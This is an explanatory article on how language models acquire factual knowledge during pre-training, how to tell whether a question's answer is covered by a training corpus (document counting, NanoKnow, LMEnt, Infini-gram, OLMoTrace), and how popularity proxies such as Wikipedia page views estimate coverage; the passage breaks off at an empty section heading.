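# Testing language models on knowledge beyond Wikipedia: questions answerable from training data and questions that need retrieval

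## Closed-book questions, retrieval, and what makes a question easy or hard

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, called the pre-training corpus. Most of what the model can later state about the world comes from this corpus. But no corpus contains every fact, and when asked about a missing one, the model can only guess, decline to answer, or look the answer up. People who build factual tests would like to know in advance which questions are about missing facts. This is hard, partly because "easy" has at least three different meanings in this field.

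### How facts get into a model

Pre-training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the positions t in the corpus.

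Suppose one page in the corpus contains the sentence "The Tarnwick footbridge opened in 1931" (an invented example). Training on that page makes "1931" a little more likely after those words, and may also make it more likely after other wordings that call for the same date, but no step stores the date as a fact. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, describe how each encounter with a fact raises the probability of the right words by a small amount, and how some of that gain fades while the model trains on other text, so a single mention may have very little lasting effect. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, point out that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

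A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, with no text supplied. For a fact to count, the weights have to store it (encoding), and the model has to produce it when someone asks in an ordinary way (recall). A model might complete "The Tarnwick footbridge opened in" correctly but fail on "Which footbridge opened in 1931?", in which case it has encoded the fact but cannot always recall it.

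### Closed-book and open-book tests

Roberts and colleagues also named the standard test of parametric knowledge "closed-book question answering". In this test, the model gets only the question. In an open-book test, it also gets supporting text, either from a search or directly from the experimenter. An oracle passage is text that the experimenter supplies because it is known to contain the answer. If the model still fails when given one, search errors cannot be the cause.

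Outside the laboratory nobody hands over the right passage, so a system has to find it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection of documents, the datastore, for each question and giving the model what the search returns. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term, and their system shows the parts clearly. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into chunks of 100 words, about 21 million in all. One neural network turned each chunk z into a vector d(z), a list of numbers meant to capture what the chunk is about, and the index stored those vectors. For a question x, a second network produced a vector q(x). The search returned the k chunks with the largest product d(z)·q(x), and the model generated its answer y with the question and a retrieved chunk in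 front of it. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer is a weighted average over the retrieved chunks:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k chunks z.

Here p(z | x) measures how well the chunk z fits the question x, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer y given the question and the chunk.

Simpler designs drop the averaging. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses an off-the-shelf search system to fetch Wikipedia text and adds that text to the question. The search can also work without neural networks. BM25, an older method that many studies still use, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

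Retrieval requires extra storage and extra computation at inference, as *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes. It can also return a distractor, a passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer. A benchmark meant to test retrieval may not do so if the model already knows the answers. A benchmark's knowledge leakage is the share of its questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval.

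A benchmark can grade answers by exact match or with an LLM judge. Exact match accepts an answer if it is the same string as one of the reference answers or, in looser versions, contains one. This takes little compute but sometimes rejects correct answers. Roberts and colleagues describe a question about where the United States launches space shuttles from. The only reference answer was "florida", so a model that named a launch pad at Kennedy got no credit. An LLM judge is a second language model that checks whether the answer agrees with the reference. It can accept differences of wording, but it makes errors of its own.

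### Why so many questions come from Wikipedia

Most of the well-known factual tests draw on Wikipedia. SQuAD contains questions people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Natural Questions pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages. TriviaQA pairs quiz questions with evidence from Wikipedia and the wider web. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021) surveys 60 datasets, 23 of which use Wikipedia as a source of passages. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating factual benchmarks automatically, still takes Wikipedia articles as its input.

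The reasons are mostly practical. Wikipedia is free and tidily written, and each article covers one subject and has a stable title and citations. The citations are less trustworthy than people assume. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that, in articles about notable people, the accessible sources did not support about 27% of the claims checked in the body text. Wikipedia is also small enough to index in full. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) tied eleven datasets covering five kinds of task to a single snapshot of 5.9 million articles, so that researchers could build one index and compare results across all eleven datasets.

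Wikipedia also publishes page views, which roughly measure how much attention a subject gets. *MAPLE* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a year of monthly page views as a proxy for how often a subject appeared in a model's training data. When outsiders cannot search the training corpus, a proxy like this may be the only measure available.

Developers rarely publish their training data, but nearly everyone assumes that it includes Wikipedia. For this reason, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) requires every answer in its closed-book test to be supported by Wikipedia. If the model was likely exposed to a fact, a wrong answer is some evidence of poor recall. The assumption is safer for Wikipedia as a whole than for any given sentence, since editors add, change and delete pages all the time and a corpus captures only certain versions.

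Questions drawn from Wikipedia leave out much of what people ask about. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) collected subjects that users had mentioned to chatbots, and just over half had no Wikipedia page. The list includes a driving school, a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA and joystick-emulation software. Local bodies and the working knowledge of professions are also thinly documented. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) mentions local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts, diagnostic workflows and technical practices that people rarely write down. Private documents such as contracts, patient records and a company's internal manuals are not normally on the public web. Some benchmark builders have tried to correct for some of these omissions. The Russian-language test in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for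 example, supplements encyclopedia facts with questions drawn from everyday search queries.

The corpus may still contain facts about a subject that has no Wikipedia page. The driving school probably has a website, and the corpus may well include it.

### Three meanings of "easy"

A question is covered if the corpus states its answer and uncovered if it doesn't, and coverage is one reason to call a question easy. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) uses the words "supported" and "unsupported", and its examples show that a page can contain the answer string without answering the question. One question asks whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, and the reference answer is Rihanna. The corpus page that the paper's search found mentions Rihanna only as someone Icelandic musicians have worked with, so the question is unsupported. Coverage also varies in degree, which can be measured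 by the relevant document count, the number of corpus documents that bear on a question. Researchers often estimate this count by counting documents that name both the subject and the answer.

A question can also seem easier or harder than it is because of how popular its subject is, whether popularity means how many people look the subject up or how many documents mention it. A famous footballer's page may draw millions of readers while no document gives the name of his first landlady. A page about an obscure beetle may have almost no readers, yet a dozen biodiversity sites may repeat the beetle's measurements. The phrase "long-tail fact" is ambiguous because it can mean a fact that few documents state or a fact about a subject that few people look up. Badhe and colleagues found no single agreed definition, so any report of a result about the long tail needs to state which measure it used.

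Finally, a question is easy for a given model if that model answers it correctly closed-book. Such questions are labeled known to the model, and all others unknown. The label may change with the model, even if the corpus stays the same, and with the wording of the prompt. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a four-step scale instead of a yes-or-no label. It tests each question with several prompts and grades the fact from "HighlyKnown", if the model is always right, down to "Unknown", if it is never right.

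People confuse these meanings because they often go together. People write more about popular subjects, and models tend to learn repeated facts, so they answer questions about those subjects well. The table compares coverage with what the model knows, since confusing those two does the most harm. Everything in the table except Lisbon is invented.

| | Known: the model answers correctly closed-book | Unknown: the model does not |
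|---|---|---|
| **Covered:** the corpus states the answer | "What is the capital of Portugal?" Answer from memory; a search adds cost and perhaps a distractor. | "When did the Tarnwick footbridge open?" One local-history page gives the year. Help the model recall it, or retrieve the page again. |
| **Uncovered:** the corpus does not state the answer | "In what language does Tarnwick parish council keep its minutes?" English is a sound guess for an English village. Check it if the answer matters. | "What did the council pay to repaint the footbridge last spring?" Search a datastore that holds the council's accounts, or admit ignorance. |

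A model can correctly answer an uncovered question, meaning one whose answer was not found in the training corpus. The model may infer the answer from other facts or guess correctly, or the "uncovered" label may be wrong because the corpus search missed a page. A correct answer alone therefore does not show that the model learned the fact from a document that stated it.

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, draw a similar square for a different purpose. They study honesty, so they want the model to answer "I don't know" to an uncovered question, and their square has no separate cell for lucky guesses. They also object to using a model's failures to mark the limits of its knowledge. A model that answers a question correctly on only some tries may have learned the fact but have trouble expressing it.

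Questions about events after a model's training data ends are more reliably unanswerable from that data than questions about obscure facts. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) takes questions from news articles published in mid-November 2025, months after the tested models' training data ended. Earlier documents may still have contained clues to some of the events.

### Covered is not the same as contaminated

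One purpose of pre-training is to learn facts from text. If the corpus says that a footbridge opened in 1931 and the model can later report the year, training has worked. Contamination occurs when the corpus contains the test itself, with the question next to its reference answer, perhaps because someone posted the dataset online. The model may then have learned to produce a particular string after a particular question. This inflates the score, which then doesn't show whether the model could handle the same fact in other words.

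The literature does not always distinguish between contamination and coverage. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the field has no unified definition of contamination, and under the broadest definitions nearly all coverage would qualify. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) includes any leaked information that gives a signal for the correct label. Read on its own, that definition would make an ordinary encyclopedia article a contaminant, although the paper later describes contaminating text as derived from the test set. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) ranks contamination by severity, from text on the same topic or from the same source up to complete test items with their labels. For factual questions, the lowest level includes ordinary writing on the subject.

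Overlap between training data and tests is hard to avoid with Wikipedia, because it serves as both training data and a source of test questions. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) repeats a distinction between exposure to the original text behind a test and exposure to the test's annotations. A SQuAD question is covered if its Wikipedia paragraph is in the training corpus, and contaminated if the corpus contains a copy of the question with its marked answer. The same question can be both. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) finds that standard filters do not catch reworded copies, which carry the test item without its exact string.

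### The simple hypothesis

If we set contamination aside, an obvious rule is that a model should search only when its training data doesn't cover the question. This rule is attractive because it would let anyone with access to the data determine beforehand which questions need retrieval, by checking the data instead of testing the model.

Cheng and colleagues come close to half of the rule that models can answer questions covered by their training data closed-book and need retrieval for the rest. They write that a question is generally guaranteed to require search only when its answer is missing from the training data and present in the search results. This does not imply that models can answer covered questions without search, and Joo and colleagues doubt that they can. In their view, a fact's presence in the corpus gives the model an opportunity to learn it but does not guarantee that it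 will. The rule is wrong about covered questions if models often miss them closed-book but get them right once the passage is in the prompt. It is wrong about uncovered questions if models answer many of them correctly with no help.

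## Checking whether the training corpus contains the answer

The rule that a model should search only for facts its training corpus lacks is useful only to someone who can find out which facts those are. If the corpus is open, a researcher can search it for the answer string, but a page can contain that string without answering the question. The researcher has to find a document that connects the answer with what the question asks, in a collection too large for anyone to read.

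There are two main ways to check whether a training corpus contains the answer to a question. One is to count the documents that name both the question's subject and its answer. The other is to search for promising documents and have a language model read the part of each one where the answer appears.

### Counting documents that name both subject and answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) developed the counting method in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. Their running example is the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", whose accepted answers in the dataset are Florence, City of Florence and Italy.

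The check begins with entity linking. A program picks out the names in each document and matches each one to an entry in a database of people, places and things, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" lead to the same entry. Kandpal and colleagues ran such a program over 2.1 terabytes of text from Wikipedia and four other collections used for training, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The output lists the documents that mention each entity, like the index of a book.

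The program then links the question. It reads the question and all the accepted answers together, since the extra context makes the linking more accurate, and keeps the entity that occurs most often among the answers. Here that is Florence, because "City of Florence" leads to the same entry. If the question mentions several entities, the program keeps the one that shares the most documents with the answer. Writing D(e) for the set of documents that mention entity e, the relevant document count is

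|D(Dante Alighieri) ∩ D(Florence)|

which is the number of documents that mention both.

The method relies on an earlier finding that a text naming the subject and object of a fact often states the fact too. To check how often, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 question-answer pairs from TriviaQA and, for each, read one randomly chosen document that the method had counted. The document contained enough information to answer the question in 33% of cases, contained something relevant but insufficient in 27%, and did not help in 40%. One question was which New York building by a certain architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A document that names him as the architect of the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention the record would fall in the second group. A reader could make a good guess from it, and perhaps a model could too, which makes the distinction between the groups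 less important.

An error rate like this matters little when the counts are large, but much more when they are small. If 300 documents mention both entities, about 100 of them probably answer the question, and a question with 30,000 such documents is still far better covered. For small counts, suppose each counted document has an independent one-in-three chance of answering the question. A question with a count of one then has a 67% chance of having no answering document. With a count of five the chance is 13%, and with ten it is 2%.

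Kandpal and colleagues also excluded every question with a count of zero, because they thought a zero probably came from a linking error. They excluded any question if the program found no entity in the question or none in the answer, which probably removed many whose answer was a plain number. These exclusions were reasonable for studying how accuracy changes with the count, but they mean that the method, as Kandpal and colleagues used it, never labels a question uncovered.

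Counting documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's is more reliable than counting documents that mention only one of them, though the single-entity counts are simpler. Over the whole set of questions, both single-entity counts rose with model accuracy. But among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. The single-entity counts had tracked accuracy overall only because famous names appear together more often than obscure ones.

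### Searching, matching and checking

Gu and colleagues built NanoKnow to separate questions whose answers appear in the training corpus from those whose answers don't. It uses nanochat, a family of small language models that the programmer Andrej Karpathy released along with the training data. The corpus is a shuffled portion of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and contains 97,230,848 documents. The questions are the validation sets of Natural Questions (3,610 questions) and SQuAD (10,570).

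Their pipeline starts with BM25, which gives each document d a score for a question q by adding up a contribution from every word t in the question:

score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

The factor idf(t) gives extra weight to rare words. It is roughly ln(N / n), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 97 million documents, a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, and a word found in a thousand has a weight of about 11.5.

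The rest of the formula accounts for repetition and document length. f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length, and k and b are settings. With k at 0.9 and a document of average length, a single occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, ten occurrences multiply it by only 1.74, and the multiplier never exceeds 1.9. The length term keeps long documents from ranking higher merely because they contain more words. The formula ignores meaning, so the word "lunar" on a page about landings adds nothing to the page's score for a question about the "moon".

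For each question, the search keeps the 100 highest-scoring documents. A program then converts the text to lower case, removes extra spaces, and looks for any of the reference answers. Because this can match an answer inside an unrelated word, such as "Iran" in "piranha", a language model, Qwen3-8B, checks whether each match, read with the 256 words on either side, answers the question. The question counts as covered if at least one passage passes this check.

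For example, one question asks when anyone was last on the moon. The search finds a page stating that nobody has walked there since December 1972, so the question is covered. Another asks who won last year's NCAA women's basketball title. The reference answer is South Carolina, and the page found contains those words, but only because it mentions a different team's loss to South Carolina. The language model rejects the match, so the question is uncovered. A third asks who sang "I ran all the way home". It is also uncovered, because none of the 100 documents contains the answer, the Impalas.

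The table shows the results for both datasets and the closed-book exact-match scores of d32, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters. The blended scores in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Answer string found in the top 100 documents | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Covered, after the language model's check | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| d32 exact match on covered questions | 19.6% | 11.4% |
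| d32 exact match on uncovered questions | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| d32 exact match on all questions | about 13.2% | about 8.5% |

The check removed about one in ten of the questions that had a string match. This figure isn't directly comparable with the result of the hand check by Kandpal and colleagues, in which two thirds of the documents failed to answer the question. Kandpal and colleagues judged one random document per question, whereas NanoKnow keeps a question if any of its matching documents passes, and there may be dozens of them.

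SQuAD has the higher yield, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the large amount of Wikipedia text in FineWeb-Edu. But the yield could also seem low, because every SQuAD question comes from a Wikipedia paragraph, and a corpus containing all of Wikipedia should cover nearly all of them. For the 29% of questions with no match, either the corpus lacks the paragraph or the pipeline failed to find it.

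### What a single score hides

Without the split, a researcher testing d32 on Natural Questions would see only one number:

0.662 × 19.6% + 0.338 × 0.8% ≈ 13.2%

A model could score 13.2% overall by scoring 13.2% on both the questions answerable from its training data and those that need retrieval. A model with much better recall could get the same overall score if its training corpus contained fewer of the answers.

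The blended score also depends on the share of questions the corpus covers. If it covered 90% of them, the same model with the same success rates would score about 17.7%, and if it covered half, 10.2%. One benchmark can therefore seem harder for a model than another only because the corpus covers a smaller share of its questions.

On Natural Questions, d32 gets about 87 of every 100 questions wrong, and NanoKnow labels 53 of those 87 as covered. Most of the model's failures therefore involve facts that its corpus apparently states. A model that recalled every covered answer and did no better than d32 on the rest would score about 66%. This is some evidence that a model can fail to answer a question even when its corpus contains the answer, although d32 is very small by current standards.

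### Where the labels can go wrong

Each "covered" label comes with a passage that anyone can check. Questions are labeled "uncovered" when the search finds no such passage, but the corpus may still contain the answer because a search can miss it in several ways.

The document that answers the question may rank below the top 100. On a much-discussed subject, thousands of documents may share the question's words, and the one with the answer may use fewer of them than the rest. The cut-off also limits how well NanoKnow can measure frequency. Gu and colleagues group covered questions by the number of documents that passed the check, from "rare" (1 to 5) to "high" (51 or more). Since the check covers at most 100 documents per question, a fact stated in 100 documents and one stated in 100,000 can fall in the same group. Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA questions are often about facts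 with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, so these groups don't capture much of the variation in frequency.

The document may also word the answer differently. Natural Questions sometimes lists several accepted answers, but no list includes every possible wording. If the reference is "December 1972", a page that says the last astronauts left the moon on "December 14, 1972" fails the string match because the day comes between the month and the year, so the page is never passed to the language model. About three quarters of the uncovered Natural Questions failed at this stage because none of the 100 documents contained a string match.

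Sometimes the answer can be found only by combining several documents. One page might state that the Tarnwick footbridge opened in the same year as the village chapel, and another might date the chapel to 1931. Neither passage would pass the check on its own, but a model that had learned from both might work out the year the footbridge opened.

The language model that checks the passages also makes mistakes. It may reject a good passage because the subject's name appears more than 256 words earlier. It may also accept a bad one, which is more serious because one accepted passage is enough to mark a question as covered. If the checker wrongly accepted 1% of irrelevant passages, and its errors were independent, a question with 20 coincidental matches would have an 18% chance of being wrongly marked as covered.

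The check can miss answers that are in the corpus if they rank low in the search results, are worded unexpectedly or are spread across several passages. The true share of questions the corpus covers is therefore probably somewhat higher than 66.2%, unless the checker is very lenient.

### How much a score near zero proves

To validate the uncovered labels, Gu and colleagues gave those questions to d32 closed-book. It answered 0.8% of the Natural Questions and 1.5% of the SQuAD questions correctly. Its accuracy was about 25 times higher on the covered Natural Questions and nearly eight times higher on the covered SQuAD questions. This gap shows that the labels are not arbitrary, because d32 would otherwise have done equally well on covered and uncovered questions.

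The "uncovered" labels could still contain a fair number of errors. Suppose that a share m of the "uncovered" Natural Questions are actually covered, that d32 answers these as often as other covered questions (19.6%), and that it never guesses the answers to the rest. Then m × 19.6% = 0.8%, its score on the "uncovered" questions, so m is about 4%. The same calculation for SQuAD gives 13%. But the answers that the search missed probably appear in few documents or in unusual wording, and models do worse on rare facts. If d32 could answer only 4% of the mislabeled questions, a fifth of the "uncovered" Natural Questions could be mislabeled and its score would still be 0.8%.

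This test would not work with a weaker model. Three checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) of the smallest nanochat size, d20, scored between 0.3% and 0.4% on *covered* Natural Questions, so we could not use a score of zero on the uncovered ones to check the labels. These models scored under 3% even with the right passage in the prompt, which suggests that they can barely do the task, regardless of what facts they have learned.

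A stronger model would make the test more sensitive, up to a point. Gu and colleagues' best d34 checkpoints, with 2.2 billion parameters, reached 25.0% on the covered Natural Questions. But stronger models are also better at inferring and guessing, so their correct answers are weaker evidence that a label is wrong. It would probably be more informative to have people search the corpus by hand for answers to a few hundred uncovered questions, trying different wordings.

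### Whether the model read the whole corpus

A nanochat model often hasn't trained on a given document in the corpus, though the argument so far has assumed that it has. NanoKnow's index covers all 1,823 files of the corpus, about 171 gigabytes. By default, nanochat trains on only about 24 gigabytes, according to Simon Willison's blog. The description of one d20 model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists 240 files and 11.2 billion tokens. Another Hugging Face page gives the same token count and puts the full training set at 100 billion tokens.

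A model trained on 240 of the 1,823 files has used about 13% of the corpus. If only one document answers a question, there is about a 13% chance that the model trained on it. If five documents scattered at random answer it, the chance that the model trained on at least one is about even. Many questions whose answers appear in the full corpus are therefore not answered in this model's training data, especially questions about rare facts.

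The problem is much smaller for the largest models. *nanochat-d34-finetuned*, which describes a d34 model, reports that its base version was trained on 88.7 billion tokens, which would be most of the corpus. So when d34 does better than d20, part of the gap may come from the amount of text each was trained on, not only from their difference in size.

A smaller source of error is that a model could learn a fact after pre-training that the FineWeb-Edu index doesn't contain. For example, nanochat is later trained on conversations and multiple-choice questions, with 568,000 examples in the first of these stages, according to Willison.

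### Marking the entities before training

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) know what their models have been trained on because they trained them, with up to 1 billion parameters each, on a corpus they had annotated. The corpus is English Wikipedia, divided into 10.5 million chunks with 3.6 billion tokens in total. Each chunk has a number that researchers can use to look up the training step in which a model was trained on it.

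The annotations catch mentions that a string search would miss. The Wikipedia article on the American football player Josh Allen first calls his team the "Buffalo Bills", then "Buffalo", then "the team", and later uses "Buffalo" for the city in New York. A search for "Buffalo Bills" finds only the full name, while one for "Buffalo" returns both the team and the city, as well as the animal in other articles.

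LMEnt labels each mention with the Wikidata identifier of the thing it refers to, using three kinds of evidence:

- **Hyperlinks.** Wikipedia's editors add these by hand, which makes them the most reliable evidence, but the style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article.
- **Entity linking.** A program matches explicit names to entries and reports its confidence. For the later "Buffalo", it chose the city with a confidence of 0.98.
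- **Coreference resolution.** Another program groups the words in an article that refer to the same thing. If "the team" falls into a group with "Buffalo Bills", it gets the identifier of the football team.

When a group could belong to more than one entity, the software favours the entity whose name shares more text with the mention. For example, the phrase "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital in Buffalo" names two entities, and the software links "the hospital" to John R. Oishei Children's Hospital rather than to Buffalo.

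To compare LMEnt with string search, Gottesman and colleagues took 1,000 entities, retrieved chunks for each by both methods, and had a language model judge whether up to 100 sampled chunks mentioned the entity. LMEnt found more correct chunks for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the version of string search. Its precision, the share of retrieved chunks that were correct, stayed above 97% even when it retrieved very large numbers of chunks, while the precision of a case-sensitive search for the entity's main name fell to 84%.

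The usual remedy for missed mentions is to search for aliases as well, but here that reduced precision, which fell as low as 27% for a search that ignored case and included aliases. An alias can match text about something else. For example, Buffalo's aliases include "City of Light", a name that most writers use for Paris.

A small hand check suggests that the annotations have few errors. Gottesman and colleagues read 112 mentions and found three mistakes. In one, the software had linked an outlaw named George Kilroy to a science fiction story. Leaving out coreference made little difference to the results, but their comparison can't really show how much coreference helps, because the judge was given only a short window of text around each mention and often couldn't tell who "he" was.

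LMEnt's identifiers record which entities a passage mentions, but not what it says about them. For example, a chunk can mention both Dante and Florence without giving Dante's birthplace. Such annotation would make Kandpal and colleagues' lists more complete and accurate, but a person or model would still have to read the documents to confirm that they answer the question.

Annotation also takes a lot of computing time. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end graphics processors five days. At the same rate, a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens would take one processor about 140 years, or a thousand processors about seven weeks. Most web pages also have no links to Wikipedia entries, so the annotation would have to rely on less reliable evidence.

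### Searching trillions of tokens

For corpora of that size, the practical tools still look for exact strings. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine that covers 5 trillion tokens from four open collections. It uses a data structure called a suffix array, which is easiest to understand from a tiny example. Take the text "aabaca" and list all of its suffixes, meaning the pieces that run from some position to the end. In alphabetical order they are:

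a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca

Each occurrence of a string in the text begins a suffix, and alphabetical order puts all those suffixes next to one another. To count the letter "a", the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with "a". That block contains four suffixes, so the letter occurs four times. The program finds the ends of the block by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 halvings. The index stores only the position where each suffix starts, so the index and the text together need 7 bytes per token.

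On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine counts a string in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It can also find documents that contain a combination of strings, such as "Tarnwick footbridge" together with either "1931" or "nineteen thirty-one". This gives researchers a version of the co-occurrence count without entity linking. This count will miss the same kinds of mention as other string searches, and a long list of aliases may again make the results worse.

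Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, adapted the same engine to start from something a model has written. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their full training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Given a response, the tool takes five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
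2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To measure this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, so long runs of uncommon words come out on top.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and documents that appear more than once.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response together as the query.

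In a test on 98 conversations, the tool took about 4.5 seconds per response, with responses averaging 458 tokens. In one example, an OLMo model's response connects the Space Needle in Seattle with the 1962 World's Fair. The tool finds the same words in the training data, and a user can open the documents and look up the web pages they came from.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating such a match as the place where the model learned the fact. The documents that the tool displays did not necessarily cause the output. Nor are they evidence that it is true, since people publish false sentences and a model can repeat them. A search that starts from the model's answers is also a poor way to measure coverage, because it can't reveal the facts that the model fails to produce. To find those, a researcher has to start from the questions, as NanoKnow does.

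Small changes in wording can also make exact matching fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of how well OLMoTrace finds the original source of computer code after variable names are changed. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on mean reciprocal rank, a measure that reaches 100 if the true source always comes first. The new names broke the matching text into short fragments that many documents shared. Paraphrasing a sentence that states a fact probably has a similar effect.

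Outsiders can't use any of these methods directly on a corpus that its developer keeps private. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in OpenWebText, a public collection gathered in a similar way, and scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's training data. This approach has some support, because when they ranked TriviaQA questions by relevant document count in each of their five collections, the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). A count from one web corpus is therefore a good guide to which facts are common in another, but a much poorer guide to whether a closed corpus contains a fact that only one or two documents state.

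## Estimating coverage from popularity when the corpus is closed

To estimate which questions a private corpus covers, researchers need a measurable proxy that tends to rise with the number of documents that state a fact. Proxies range from document counts in another corpus to the number of people who read a Wikipedia page. Most of them measure how well known the question's subject is rather than how often documents state the answer.

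### Borrowing an open corpus

The closest substitute for a private corpus is a public one, since the facts that are common in one corpus tend to be common in others. To compare their rankings of TriviaQA questions across five collections, Kandpal and colleagues used Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's ranks in the two collections. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

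The correlations between Wikipedia and the other four collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. Among those four (C4, OpenWebText, the Pile and the English part of ROOTS), they ranged from 0.94 to 0.97. OpenWebText is 39 gigabytes and the Pile is 825, yet the questions fall in nearly the same order in both, with a correlation of 0.96.

The evidence is weaker for rare facts. TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, and such a wide range makes high correlations between collections easy to get. If one fact has 50,000 documents in a collection and another has 200, the first will rank higher in nearly any other collection. Among facts with one to five documents, a couple of chance mentions can reverse the order, so agreement between collections is probably much lower.

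A ranking also leaves the number of documents unknown. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from a smaller corpus, but this only partly solves the problem. If the private corpus were 20 times larger, a count of 50 would become 1,000, but a count of zero would stay zero, so the method would miss any facts that appear only in the larger corpus.

### Page views

Borrowed counts also require knowing the answer. To count the documents that name both Dante and Florence, a system must already know that the answer is Florence, which it doesn't when it is deciding whether to search. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues looked for a measure that needs only the question. They chose the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which are much easier to get than entity counts for a whole corpus.

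Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions, to test the measure. Older datasets such as Natural Questions cover mainly popular subjects and include few obscure ones. Each PopQA question comes from an entry in Wikidata, a public database that stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers picked 16 relations, including place of birth, director and occupation, and wrote one question template for each, such as "In what city was [subject] born?" Any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation counts as correct.

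Most subjects in Wikidata are obscure, so a purely random sample would have contained too few famous ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore measured f, the frequency of the subject's names in an 800-megabyte sample of C4. They drew a random number R between 0 and 1 and kept the entry only if

f > exp(8R − 6)

A subject with f of 8 or more always passes, and one whose names never appear in the sample always fails. The sample is only about 1/380 of C4, so a name that appears there is probably not very rare on the web. PopQA's "unpopular" end therefore leaves out the most obscure subjects, except those that share a name with something common, like the film *Black*.

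Page views can stand in for document counts if people write about the same subjects they read about, and if their reading interests when the views are counted resemble those from the years when the corpus was assembled. Both assumptions can fail. For example, a minor politician's page may have few readers until an election held after the developer has finished collecting text. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their popularity measure depends on when it is measured and may not match how often people discuss a subject on the web.

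Page views predict accuracy, though loosely. For almost every relation, models did better when the subject had more views. The correlation between the logarithm of the views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model in the study and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. A correlation of 0.4 means that views account for about 16% of the variation in whether the GPT-3 model answers correctly. Views are therefore useful for predicting average accuracy over a thousand questions but not much help with any single question.

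Some relations break the pattern because the model can guess the answer. Accuracy on "In what country is [subject]?" was high and showed no trend with popularity, probably because place names often indicate the country. When asked what color something is, models tended to give the most common answer, such as red. In EntityQuestions, an older dataset sampled by the number of Wikipedia links to each subject, many of the least popular questions about capitals contain their own answers. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Correct answers to questions like these are not evidence of coverage, whatever the subject's popularity.

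The copy of PopQA that akariasai posted on Hugging Face lists page views for each question's answer as well as its subject. A researcher could use both figures, but a popular subject and a popular answer may not appear together in any document.

### Bands and cut-offs

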